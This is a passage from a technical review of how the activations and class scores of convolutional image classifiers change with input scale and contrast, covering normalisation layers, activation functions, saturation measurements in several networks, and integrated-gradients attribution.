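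ConvNeXt applies layer normalisation directly after its first convolution, which gives LN(Wx + b/s) before any other layer. No skip connection carries the original scale past this point, so every later activation settles at a fixed value as s grows. If the layer normalisations were only inside the blocks, the skip connection around each block would let through a part of the signal proportional to s. The designers added the normalisation after the first convolution because training had diverged when they moved downsampling into separate layers, and normalising wherever the resolution changes made it stable.

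ConvNeXt also normalises over fewer values than Wu and He's definition of layer normalisation implies, because its code computes the mean and standard deviation over the channels at each position separately. If one corner of a photograph has the same pattern as another but a tenth of the contrast, the two corners give the same output, apart from the effect of b and ε. A layer that also averaged over positions would preserve the tenfold difference.

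In an untrained ConvNeXt all the convolution biases are zero, so the network is invariant to input scale except through ε. PyTorch's code draws the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a patch whose 48 preprocessed values have a typical size of 1, the channel values have a spread of about 0.02 × √48 = 0.14. Scaling the input to about 0.7% of its original strength reduces this spread to 0.001, below which ε dominates the normalisation. Any dependence on scale above that level comes from learned biases. The strength of this dependence after training is determined by the size of b relative to Wx, which the architecture doesn't fix.

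When a photograph is darkened towards black, b also includes the extra first-layer bias −W(m/σ). This applies even at the borders, because ConvNeXt's first convolution has no padding. The extra bias can be large, so dimming a photograph may change ConvNeXt's activations much more than scaling it around the zero point.

A final layer normalisation sits just before the classifier. In the smallest version, it receives 768 values and outputs a vector of length at most √768, or about 28, before the learned multipliers and shifts. Each class score is a weighted sum of the resulting values, so the scores stay within fixed limits however large the input is. The theorem by Hein and colleagues, in which one class's probability approaches 1 as the input grows, doesn't cover layer normalisation, and its conclusion doesn't hold here.

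Liu and colleagues reported that replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation raised ConvNeXt's ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 81.5%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how a network handles input scale.

### How much information the layers discard

The set of activations used to compute μ and τ determines which differences in strength survive. Layer normalisation over a whole image removes the image's overall contrast but keeps the relative strengths of channels and positions. Instance normalisation also removes the differences in strength between channels. According to *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, the average of a channel after instance normalisation is β for every image. Without a ReLU in between, average pooling over the whole channel would therefore remove all information about the image.

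Wu and He trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each type of layer, using 32 images per processor. The error rate was 23.6% with batch normalisation, 24.1% with group normalisation, 25.3% with layer normalisation and 28.4% with instance normalisation. Group normalisation removes contrast within each block of channels, yet its error rate is only half a percentage point higher than that of batch normalisation, and Wu and He suspect that even this gap comes from losing a useful randomness in batch statistics. It seems that a classifier doesn't need the overall contrast of an image but does need the relative strengths of at least some channels. The comparison is indirect because the layers also affect how easily a network trains.

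### Batch normalisation in its two modes

At test time, batch normalisation only multiplies its input by a fixed factor and adds a bias, and Wu and He even say that no normalisation takes place then.

During training the layer does respond to the current images, but it shares its statistics among them. Ba and colleagues accordingly list batch normalisation as invariant when the whole dataset changes scale and not when a single image does. Suppose a batch has 32 images whose activations in some channel average zero and have equal spread. Multiplying one image by s multiplies its normalised activations by

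s/√((31 + s²)/32)

This factor is 1.91 at s = 2 and 4.94 at s = 10, and it cannot exceed √32, or 5.66. The activations of a single scaled-up image therefore level off, but only when s is well above 1. Scaling up one image also shrinks the activations of the other 31 images in the batch, to about half their normal size at s = 10.

With one image in the batch, the ceiling is 1 and the layer becomes instance normalisation. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that batch normalisation is still well defined for a single image in a convolutional network, because it can average over positions. Software therefore gives no error if a researcher feeds one image to a network left in training mode. The scaling curves will then look flat, even though the network's test-time responses may be nearly proportional to input scale. Layer normalisation avoids this problem because it does the same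 computation in training and test modes.

### Local response normalisation in AlexNet

AlexNet uses an older layer that divides each activation by a function of its neighbours. For channel i at one position, the output is

bᵢ = aᵢ/(k + α Σ aⱼ²)^β

The sum runs over five adjacent channels at the same position, including channel i. The documentation of Chainer, a neural-network library, gives the constants k = 2, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75, with a reference to the AlexNet paper. (This β is a power, not a learned shift.)

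Let t = α Σ aⱼ². If all five activities grow in proportion to s, t grows as s², so increasing the input by 1% increases t by 2%. The numerator contributes an exponent of 1, and the denominator subtracts 0.75 × 2t/(2 + t). Hence

e = 1 − 1.5t/(2 + t)

For faint inputs, t is close to 0 and the layer just divides by 2^0.75, or 1.68. The exponent reaches zero when 1.5t = 2 + t, at t = 4, and approaches −0.5 as t grows. At t = 4 the squared activities sum to 40,000, so the five activities have a norm of 200. The next table gives the norm before and after division, assuming all five channels have the same denominator.

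| Norm of the five activities | t | Norm after division | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 27.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 43.9 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 4 | 52.2 | 0 |
| 400 | 16 | 45.8 | −0.33 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.2 | −0.47 |

Between 100 and 400, the output stays within 16% of its peak, so someone who tested only that range could easily conclude that the layer is invariant. Outside that range, the output is nearly proportional to the input for weak inputs and declines for strong ones.

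The decline carries over to later layers. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, by Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), lists a normalisation layer after each of AlexNet's first two ReLU layers in its table of architectures. As the input scale s grows without limit, the first normalisation's output shrinks in proportion to 1/√s. The input to the second convolution therefore approaches zero, and its output comes to depend only on its biases. In the limit, the deep layers give the same response to every image. They also do this for extremely faint images, although the two responses may differ. The decline is slow, and the norm after division falls to a tenth of its peak only when the activities are about 180 times as strong as at the peak. Images with valid pixel values probably can't produce activities that strong.

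Local response normalisation can also change which channel is the strongest. Suppose two channels have activities of 300 and 60, are too far apart to affect each other, and have inactive neighbours. Normalisation reduces their activities to 49.7 and 31.5. Doubling the input raises the original activities to 600 and 120, but normalisation reduces these to 39.2 and 47.5, so the second channel is now stronger. Layer normalisation without biases can't do this, because it divides all the channels at a position by the same number.

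Mahendran and Vedaldi write that rescaling an image has no effect on the output of networks with normalisation layers, but this isn't correct for AlexNet, one of the networks they study. It would hold for this type of layer if k were 0, the power β were 0.5 and there were no biases anywhere before the layer. They point out that the classical image descriptors SIFT and HOG normalise in this way, dividing a block of values by its length. In general, the layer's output changes with input scale with a local exponent of 1 − 2βt/(k + t). This approaches 1 − 2β as t grows, so any power above 0.5 makes strong responses fall as the input is scaled up. Models of the visual cortex use a related operation whose output levels off instead, and *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes it as discarding the magnitude of contrast.

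The position of the peak depends on the software. PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm* has a default k of 1 and divides α by the number of channels in the sum. With five channels, this moves the peak from a norm of 200 to 316. *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a study of microscope images taken during surgery, uses the same form with α = 1, which lowers the peak to about 3.2. Some versions of AlexNet leave the layer out. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases makes the network proportional, but this can be true only of those versions.

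*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) says that ReLU neurons scale up with unusually large inputs instead of saturating. However, the networks in that paper also use local response normalisation, which can make a ReLU's normalised output level off or fall as its input grows if the power in the normalisation's denominator is 0.5 or more.

### Activation functions with a ceiling

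Some activation functions limit a unit's response regardless of the layers before them. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 for large positive z. If z grows in proportion to the input scale s, the response's local exponent in s is z(1 − sigmoid(z)), which never exceeds 0.28. If z is negative, the response falls from 0.5 towards zero as s increases.

Tanh has the same S shape but passes through zero, so it is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small. Its exponent is 2z/sinh(2z), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is 0.55 at z = 1 and 0.03 at z = 3. ReLU6 is a ReLU capped at 6, so its exponent is 1 up to that point and 0 beyond it.

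A ceiling on activations and a normalisation layer both stop responses from growing with input scale, but a ceiling distorts the pattern across units. ReLU6, which caps activations at 6, leaves inputs of 1 and 3 to two units unchanged. Doubling the inputs gives 2 and 6, but multiplying them by six gives 6 for both units, so the original ratio is lost. For very strong inputs, the output of a layer of ReLU6 units shows only which units are active. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, applies ReLU6 right after its first convolution, which also limits every later activation.

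### Smooth functions and gates

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by sigmoid(z). For large positive z, both multipliers are close to 1, so both functions return almost exactly z.

GELU and SiLU are also nearly proportional to z for very small inputs, but with a slope of about 0.5, because both multipliers equal 0.5 at zero. Between small and large positive inputs, the output rises from about z/2 to about z, so the exponent exceeds 1. It peaks at 1.29 for GELU, near z = 0.8, and at 1.28 for SiLU, near z = 1.3. As z becomes more negative, the output falls to a minimum of −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, then returns towards zero. A unit with a negative z can therefore give a small negative response to a faint image and almost no response to a strong one.

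Whether this curvature matters depends on the layer before the activation function. In ConvNeXt, layer normalisation precedes the GELU in every block, so the size of z depends little on input scale. EfficientNet, a family of networks with SiLU, uses batch normalisation, so z does change with input scale at test time.

Squeeze-and-excitation, which Liu and colleagues list among the components of EfficientNetV2, multiplies each channel by a gate between 0 and 1. To compute the gates, the network averages every channel over all positions, passes the averages through two small layers and applies a sigmoid. If h is a channel and q the number that enters its sigmoid, the output is h × sigmoid(q). Both factors depend on input scale. When the two small layers are proportional, q grows with s, and an active unit's exponent is

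e = 1 + q(1 − sigmoid(q))

This is the exponent of SiLU with q in place of z, because SiLU gates itself. In squeeze-and-excitation, however, q can be negative while h is positive. If h = s and q = −s, the output is 0.27 at s = 1, 0.24 at s = 2 and 0.07 at s = 4, because the gate closes faster than the channel grows. If q = s instead, the gate opens and the output approaches s. Biases in the two small layers change the gate's starting value, but the gate is still nearly constant for faint inputs, so it leaves the channel's own exponent unchanged.

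### The components compared

When one component feeds another, their exponents multiply, provided that all the inputs to the second change by the same factor. So if a component close to the image has an exponent of 0, every later layer also has an exponent of 0, unless a skip connection bypasses that component.

In the table, each component's input is positive and proportional to s. Learned shifts are zero except in batch normalisation, which has a positive bias. The exponents are all derived from the formulas and are limits for very small and very large inputs. The last column lists the two cases that can be checked against Markou's measurements.

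| Component | Small inputs | Large inputs | Example network | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-free convolution, ReLU, max pooling | 1 | 1 | Bias-free VGG16 | Derived; Markou measured proportional output in a similar network |
| Batch normalisation at test time | 0 | 1 | ResNet-50 | Derived |
| Layer, group or instance normalisation | 1 (spread far below √ε) | 0 | ConvNeXt | Derived; Markou measured a loss of proportionality, but no exponent |
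| Local response normalisation | 1 | −0.5 | AlexNet | Derived |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0 | Gates in EfficientNetV2 | Derived |
| Tanh | 1 | 0 | LeNet-5, an early digit recogniser | Derived |
| ReLU6 | 1 | 0 | MobileNetV2 | Derived |
| GELU | 1 (slope 0.5) | 1 (slope 1) | ConvNeXt | Derived |
| SiLU | 1 (slope 0.5) | 1 (slope 1) | EfficientNet | Derived |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, gate opening | 1 | 1 | EfficientNetV2 | Derived |
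| Squeeze-and-excitation, gate closing | 1 | Negative, without limit | EfficientNetV2 | Derived |

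## What has been measured in trained networks, layer by layer?

Training sets the biases, so we can't work out by arithmetic alone how soon a trained network's units level off. Three studies from 2016 to 2020 come closest to measuring this. They examined classifiers designed between 2012 and 2015, plus a compressed VGG-16 from 2017. None of them includes ConvNeXt or any other network with layer normalisation, or plots a single hidden unit's activation against input scale.

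### GoogLeNet as photographs fade to black

In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the raw pixels of 30 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs by a factor s between 0 and 1 and ran the results through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier. For each photograph, they recorded the softmax probability of the class that scored highest at s = 1. As s increased, this probability levelled off for all 30 photographs, and for most of them by about s = 0.2.

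Softmax can produce such a plateau by itself, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose the winning class's score is 15 higher than each of the other 999 at full strength (s = 1), and this difference is proportional to s. The probability is then 2% at s = 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.75, and it barely changes after that. But the class score before softmax also levelled off, as did the probability for photographs where it ended well below 1.

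For each photograph, the researchers compared a layer's activations when the photograph was scaled by s with its activations at full strength (s = 1). They used the straight-line (L2) distance and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors. Both distances are zero at s = 1 because the two inputs are the same. In every layer they plotted, both curves flatten as s increases. In mixed5b, the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance is below 0.01 once s exceeds 0.6.

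A cosine distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the pattern across the layer at 60% of full strength is nearly the same as at full strength. By comparison, if the units were independent ReLUs with normally distributed inputs, two unrelated images would give a cosine distance of about 0.68. The table shows four ways a layer could behave at s = 0.6, with the L2 distance as a fraction of the vector's length at full strength.

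| Hypothetical layer at s = 0.6 | Cosine distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at their final values | 0 | 0 |
| All activations at 60% of their final values | 0 | 0.40 |
| Final length, but an angle of 8 degrees | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 60% of the final length and an angle of 8 degrees | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The cosine distance is zero both for a proportional layer and for one that has levelled off completely, so the evidence for levelling off comes from the L2 curves. In a proportional layer, the L2 distance would fall linearly to zero, but the measured curves drop quickly at first and then flatten. However, the L2 distance combines thousands of units and depends mostly on the strongest ones, so a weak unit could double its activation between s = 0.6 and s = 1 and barely change the total.

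The flattening can't start in the first convolution, because its weighted sums change linearly with the input scale s. Their distance from the final values therefore falls in a straight line. At least one ReLU must come before any layer that flattens. The published curves don't show whether deep layers flatten more than early ones, because Sundararajan and colleagues report a threshold only for mixed5b.

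The photographs faded to black rather than to the network's zero point, so the input also shifted uniformly, which may account for some of the changes. GoogLeNet's original design also has two early local response normalisation layers, which can flatten a response even without biases. The experiment stopped at s = 1, so it doesn't show whether the activations would stay level, rise again or decline if the photographs were scaled above their normal intensity.

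### Which kernel responds most at each contrast

In 2018, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner ran all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through eight networks at contrasts of 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 15, 30, 50, 75 and 100%. For three of the networks, the table gives the average share of positions where the same kernel was strongest at both contrast levels being compared.

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | First max pooling |
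|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 | After layer 3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | After layer 2 |
| AlexNet | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | After layer 1 |

If activations were proportional to contrast, the same kernel would stay strongest at every contrast. A share below 1 therefore shows that activations aren't proportional, but it doesn't show that kernels have stopped responding. Suppose that at contrast s, one kernel's activation is s and another's is 0.6s + 0.2. The first is stronger at full contrast (s = 1), by 1 to 0.8, but the second is stronger below s = 0.5 because of its bias. This change lowers the share even though both activations rise steadily with s.

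The averages mostly describe very faint images because seven of the eleven contrast levels are at or below 15%. Only 6 of the 55 possible pairs compare two levels of 30% or more. The strongest kernel changes much less across the ordinary range of contrast. In Inception-V3, a high percentage of positions in all five layers have the same strongest kernel at 75% contrast as at full contrast. At 10% contrast, more than two thirds of the positions in the third layer have a different strongest kernel than at full contrast.

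Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found that the share is lowest in the last layer before the first max pooling and highest in the fifth layer in all four networks with more than one convolutional layer before that pooling (Inception-V3, VGG-16, VGG-19 and the compressed VGG-16). These networks also largely keep their accuracy down to 40% contrast. The researchers concluded that the layer before the pooling absorbs variations in contrast and keeps them from reaching later layers. The pattern is stronger for images that the network classifies with high confidence. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets, which pool straight after the first convolution, show no clear pattern. In ResNet-50, the shares are 0.70, 0.91, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.91.

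A share of 0.98 could mean that the fifth layer of Inception-V3 has become insensitive to contrast, or that one kernel with a large bias is strongest almost everywhere, whatever the image. Measuring how often two unrelated images have the same strongest kernel would help to separate these explanations. The 0.94 in the first layer may follow mostly from arithmetic. Inception-V3's usual preprocessing puts its zero point at mid-grey, and its convolutions usually have no biases of their own. Lowering the contrast would then multiply all the first layer's sums by the same factor, and only rounding could change which is largest. Rounding isn't negligible at the lowest contrast, since an image saved at 1% contrast with whole-number pixel values has at most four grey levels.

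Layers also differ in the number of competing kernels, and the strongest kernel has more chances to change when there are more of them. This can't explain the rise in VGG-16, because its fifth layer has 256 kernels and its first has only 64.

The choice of pairs also affects the comparison between networks. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner counted only pairs of contrast levels at which a network predicted the same class, because they considered the strongest kernels hard to compare when the predictions differ. This excludes many of the cases where contrast affected the network most. A network that fails at low contrast has more pairs excluded, which probably makes its shares look too high compared with those of a more robust network. Comparisons between layers of the same network don't have this problem, since all the layers are measured on the same pairs.

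A 2019 follow-up by Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner weakened the explanation based on pooling. They trained versions of Inception-V3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 from scratch under identical conditions and found that the three architectures had similar accuracy at low contrast. Placing more convolutional layers before the first pooling helped only slightly, while training on images of varied contrast mattered far more.

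The 2018 measurements are therefore good evidence that responses in early layers aren't proportional to contrast, but they reveal little about deep layers. The study covers less than half of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers and only about a twentieth of ResNet-101's.

### How early the class score levels off

The clearest figures are for the network's output. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) scaled 2,500 ImageNet photographs in 200 steps from a grey image to full strength. The grey image is all zeros after preprocessing, so each step multiplies the preprocessed photograph by a factor s between 0 and 1. For each photograph, they found the smallest s at which the correct class's score before softmax had completed 90%, 95% or 99% of its total change between the grey image and full strength. The table gives the average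 thresholds.

| Network | 90% of the range | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, for comparison | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In Inception-v3, the score covers 90% of its range in the first 28% of the path, which makes it about three times as steep there as a straight line. The last 1% of the range takes up half of the path. (These are rough figures, because each threshold is an average over photographs.)

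Miglani and colleagues measured the range from the score at the zero point, so the thresholds for a straight line are the same whether or not the score starts at zero. A low threshold therefore means that the curve bends, which can't be determined from a scaling exponent at a single strength.

Biases, including those from batch normalisation in Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, must cause all of this bending, because everything else in the three networks scales in proportion to its input. The original VGG-19 has no normalisation layers, yet its score still covers 90% of its range by the time the input reaches about half strength.

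However, these thresholds don't show whether a curve levels off or peaks and then falls, because each threshold marks only the first time the score gets that high. Suppose the full-strength image is at s = 4 in the two-unit network from the discussion of biases. The unit that levels off at 2 reaches 90% of its final activation at s = 1.8, or 45% of full strength. The unit that peaks at 2 and declines to 1 reaches 90% of its final activation at s = 0.9, or 22.5% of full strength, so it has the lower threshold even though it is falling steeply at the end. Real class scores may well be falling at full strength too, since Etmann and colleagues' results suggest that slightly strengthening the image would lower the winning score for about half of the images.

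A network whose score levels off early can still lose much of its accuracy at low contrast. ResNet-50's score levels off sooner than VGG-19's, but its accuracy falls faster. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found that reducing contrast from full to 15% lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 74% to 40%, but VGG-16's only from 70% to 53%. VGG-19 behaved much like VGG-16. A classifier's answer depends on the differences between class scores, so accuracy can fall while the correct class's score stays nearly level if another class's score changes. The two studies may also have used differently trained copies of ResNet-50.

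Miglani and colleagues also stopped at s = 1. Hein and colleagues' lemma implies that a plateau in these networks must eventually end unless the class score would be zero without the biases. However, neither study gives the strength at which the plateau ends for ordinary photographs.

### Integrated gradients and the flat stretch

Miglani and colleagues measured these curves because a flat score makes it difficult to do attribution, the task of working out how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. The simplest approach is to compute the gradient of the class score at the image, but if the score has levelled off, even an important pixel may have a tiny gradient. In one photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues examined in 2016, GoogLeNet recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. Blacking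 out parts of those areas raised the probability to 0.997, so those parts evidently weren't needed to recognise the camera.

Their remedy was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the whole path instead of using only the one at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of pixel i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ds

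where F is the network's output, x the image and x′ a baseline image that stands for the absence of a picture. They illustrate the need for it with a function of one variable, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if x had no influence, even though F would be 0 if x were 0. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full rise. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

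When the baseline is zero, the contributions of all the pixels at strength s add up to x · ∇F(sx), the slope of the scaling curve at s. Contributions from a flat stretch of the curve therefore add up to almost nothing, but the stretch can still affect the attributions because large contributions to individual pixels can cancel in the sum. For example, if an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and the gradient is (5, −5), the curve is flat, but the pixels' contributions are 5 and −5.

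Miglani and colleagues found that this happens on a large scale. They split the path where the score reaches a given percentage of its range, computed the pixel attributions for each part separately, and compared the lengths of the two attribution vectors. If the class score were proportional to input scale, a split at 90% would make the later part's vector one ninth as long as the earlier part's, and both would point in the same direction.

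| Network | Later part ÷ earlier part, split at 90% | Same, split at 99% | Cosine similarity of the parts, split at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional response, for comparison | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The flat stretch outweighs the rest in all three networks when the split is at 90%. In Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, it does so even when it accounts for only 1% of the score's rise. The low cosine similarities show that the network relies on quite different pixels at low and high strength, so scaling an image changes the gradient's direction as well as its size.

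Miglani and colleagues say the flat stretch dominates because of its length, since the individual gradients in it are smaller. That fits Inception-v3, where the stretch is about two and a half times as long as the rest of the path. But in VGG-19 the two parts are almost equally long on average, and the ratio is still 1.73. Perhaps VGG-19's gradients point in a more consistent direction in the flat stretch and so cancel less when summed. A few photographs with very early thresholds could also raise the average ratio.

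Their proposed remedy, Left IG, uses only the path up to the 90% point. To test it, they removed pixels in order of attribution, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. A larger area suggests a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.249 with ordinary integrated gradients, 0.284 with Left IG, and 0.157 with only the flat stretch. The three methods ranked in the same order on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Left IG's attributions also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image. The pixel-removal test has a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had already described: a score may drop because the altered image looks like nothing the network saw in training.

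Later methods replace the sharp cut-off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by the slope of the scaling curve at that point, so a flat stretch contributes almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, the class score climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. As the paper defines the method, the attributions add up to the integral of the squared slope, so they would need rescaling to match the change in the score. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces the straight path with one that starts at the image and repeatedly changes it to make the network's internal representation more like that of an image from another class, which lowers the score quickly. According to Zhuo and Ge, the problem with the straight path is that the gradient no longer points along it where the score is flat, though the gradient can still be large.

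Researchers still disagree on how to weight the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions over many baselines along it. If the baselines are evenly spread, a gradient at strength s gets a weight of s, so the late part of the path counts most, the opposite of Left IG. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, still treats saturation along the straight path as a known problem. These methods use the scaling curve in different ways but leave it unchanged.

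### Single units and newer networks

A limited search found no published scaling curves for single units in the deep layers of an image classifier, and no layer-by-layer measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how activations in ConvNeXt or similar networks depend on input scale. The ConvNeXt experiment in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) tests how faithful the attributions are, not how activations change with scale. How ConvNeXt's activations respond to scaling is therefore still a prediction from the network's arithmetic.

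Some studies of single units come close to measuring how responses depend on input scale. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* compares the range of responses that simple shapes and photographs produce in AlexNet's units. On average, the range for shapes was at least as large as the range for photographs in the convolutional layers, but only a third to a half as large from the first fully connected layer onwards. These results held when the experimenters changed the intensity of the shapes, but they don't give an exponent for any unit. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) targets 50 units in each of two hidden layers of ResNet-50 and searches for altered images that leave a unit's response unchanged. The search may alter many properties of an image at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

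The closest method comes from neuroscience. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) studies networks that predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. For each internal feature, it finds the orientation and width of stripes that produce the strongest response, then measures the response to those stripes at different contrasts. The same procedure would work in an image classifier, at least for early units that respond to stripes.

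Other recent work tests whole models. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compares large vision models with human observers in tasks such as detecting and matching contrast. *ConwayNet* (2026) describes a small network for handwritten digits whose first layer divides each channel by its contrast. The network classified 94% of test digits correctly at a contrast of 0.1 and 80% at 0.00001, where a person would see only uniform grey. The contrast it divides by has a lower limit of 0.000001, which does the same job as ε in layer normalisation. These results show how far built-in normalisation can extend the range of usable contrast, but the design is unusual.

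Adding layers does not always make responses level off as contrast increases. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) measured how strongly convolutional autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce images, respond to stripes of increasing contrast. Responses in two-layer networks levelled off for every stripe width, but those in a deeper network grew in proportion to contrast or faster. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because they don't need to preserve contrast as autoencoders do to reproduce an image.

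Measuring the missing curves wouldn't take much computing. With 100 photographs and 20 values of s between 0.1 and 10, the experiment needs 2,000 forward passes, each giving the activation of every unit in every layer. Results for s above 1 need separate treatment because many scaled pixels will fall outside the valid range, and clipping them would change the pixels' relative values as well as their overall scale.

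## Why do deep layers respond to scale differently from early ones?

A first-layer unit's weighted sum changes linearly with input scale. In a deep unit, the plot of weighted sum against scale can bend wherever a unit below it switches on or off, but this doesn't determine which way it will bend in a trained network. Deep layers may respond differently because biases build up from layer to layer, because of the range of contrasts in the training images, or because deep features tend to shrink when an input is unlike the training data. Only the build-up of biases has an exact theory, and that theory describes networks before training.

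### Biases build up with depth

A unit in the twentieth layer receives contributions from the biases of all twenty layers, while the image enters only at the first. How much this matters depends on the network's weights, but for random weights the average effect is easy to calculate. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculates it for wide, fully connected networks, and *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) develops a similar theory for convolutional ones.

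Let q be the average squared weighted sum in a layer, biases included. Suppose each weight is a random number with mean zero and variance V/N, where N is the number of inputs to the unit, and each bias has mean zero and variance B. In a wide layer the weighted sums then follow a normal distribution with variance q, and the value for the next layer is

q′ = V × (average of f(√q z)²) + B

where f is the activation function and z a standard normal variable. ReLU replaces half of the values with zero and leaves the rest alone, so the average is q/2. This gives the formula that *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) also derives:

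q′ = Vq/2 + B

At V = 2 the weights preserve q exactly and each layer adds B. If q₀ is the average squared weighted sum in the first layer before its bias, then after L layers

q = q₀ + LB

Doubling the image's strength multiplies q₀ by four but leaves LB unchanged. With 20 layers and a bias variance of 0.1, q rises from 1 + 2 = 3 to 4 + 2 = 6. The typical size of a weighted sum is √q, so it grows by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. The table gives the same calculation for other depths, along with the exponent of √q at the original strength, q₀/(q₀ + LB).

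| Layer | q, original image | q, doubled image | Growth in typical size | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.93 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.22 | 0.17 |

The result depends on the size of the weights. At V = 1.8, each layer shrinks the image's contribution and adds its own bias, so doubling the input makes the twentieth layer's activations only 1.18 times as large. At V = 2.2, the image's contribution grows from layer to layer, so later biases matter less and the factor is 1.60.

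Tanh removes the dependence on scale much more thoroughly. Its output never exceeds 1 in size, so q can't exceed V + B in any layer after the first, however strong the image is. Poole and colleagues show that with nonzero biases q converges to one fixed value from any starting point, often within four layers, and their simulations with 1,000 units per layer agree with the theory. q also converges without biases. If V is above 1, weak inputs grow and strong ones shrink until they reach the same size, and if V is below 1, every input shrinks towards zero.

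Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, measured how quickly this happens. The remaining difference from the fixed value shrinks with depth l in proportion to e^(−l/ξ), where ξ is a number of layers that depends on V and B. If ξ were 3, for example, about 5% of the difference would be left after nine layers. The corresponding ξ for the correlation between two images is considerably larger, and it becomes infinite at certain combinations of V and B. Poole and colleagues put typical values at about 20 layers for correlations and 4 for lengths. A deep tanh layer can therefore still respond differently to two images when its activations no longer depend on the images' scale.

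### Why random networks are a weak guide to trained ones

The bias variance of 0.1 is only an illustration. Software often sets all biases to zero before training, as in ConvNeXt. With zero biases, q stays at q₀ in every layer of the untrained ReLU network. Any build-up then comes from training, which changes weights and biases together, so they are no longer independent. Twenty independent contributions with a variance of 0.1 have a combined standard deviation of 1.41. But if training gave each contribution a size of √0.1 and the same sign, they would add up to 6.3, and if their signs and sizes balanced, they could cancel completely.

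*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) acknowledges that its tests lack the normalisation layers and skip connections that practical ReLU networks rely on. It also corrects the theory for layers of limited width. At settings where the theory for infinitely wide layers predicts that the distance between two nearby inputs stays the same, a network 64 units wide shrinks that distance by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers.

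A more serious problem is that random biases produce a curve of the wrong shape. In the example above, the typical size in layer 20 rises from 1.41 at the zero point to 1.50 at half strength and 1.73 at full strength, so only 27% of the rise happens in the first half. In Inception-v3, Miglani and colleagues found that the correct class's score completes 90% of its change in the first 28% of the path. The comparison is rough, because a class score is a single unit and √q describes a whole layer, but random biases make a response flat for faint images and steep for strong ones, while the class scores of trained networks change quickly at first and then level off. Accumulated biases can explain why deep layers depend little on scale when an image is very faint, but the plateau near full strength must come from how training arranges the biases.

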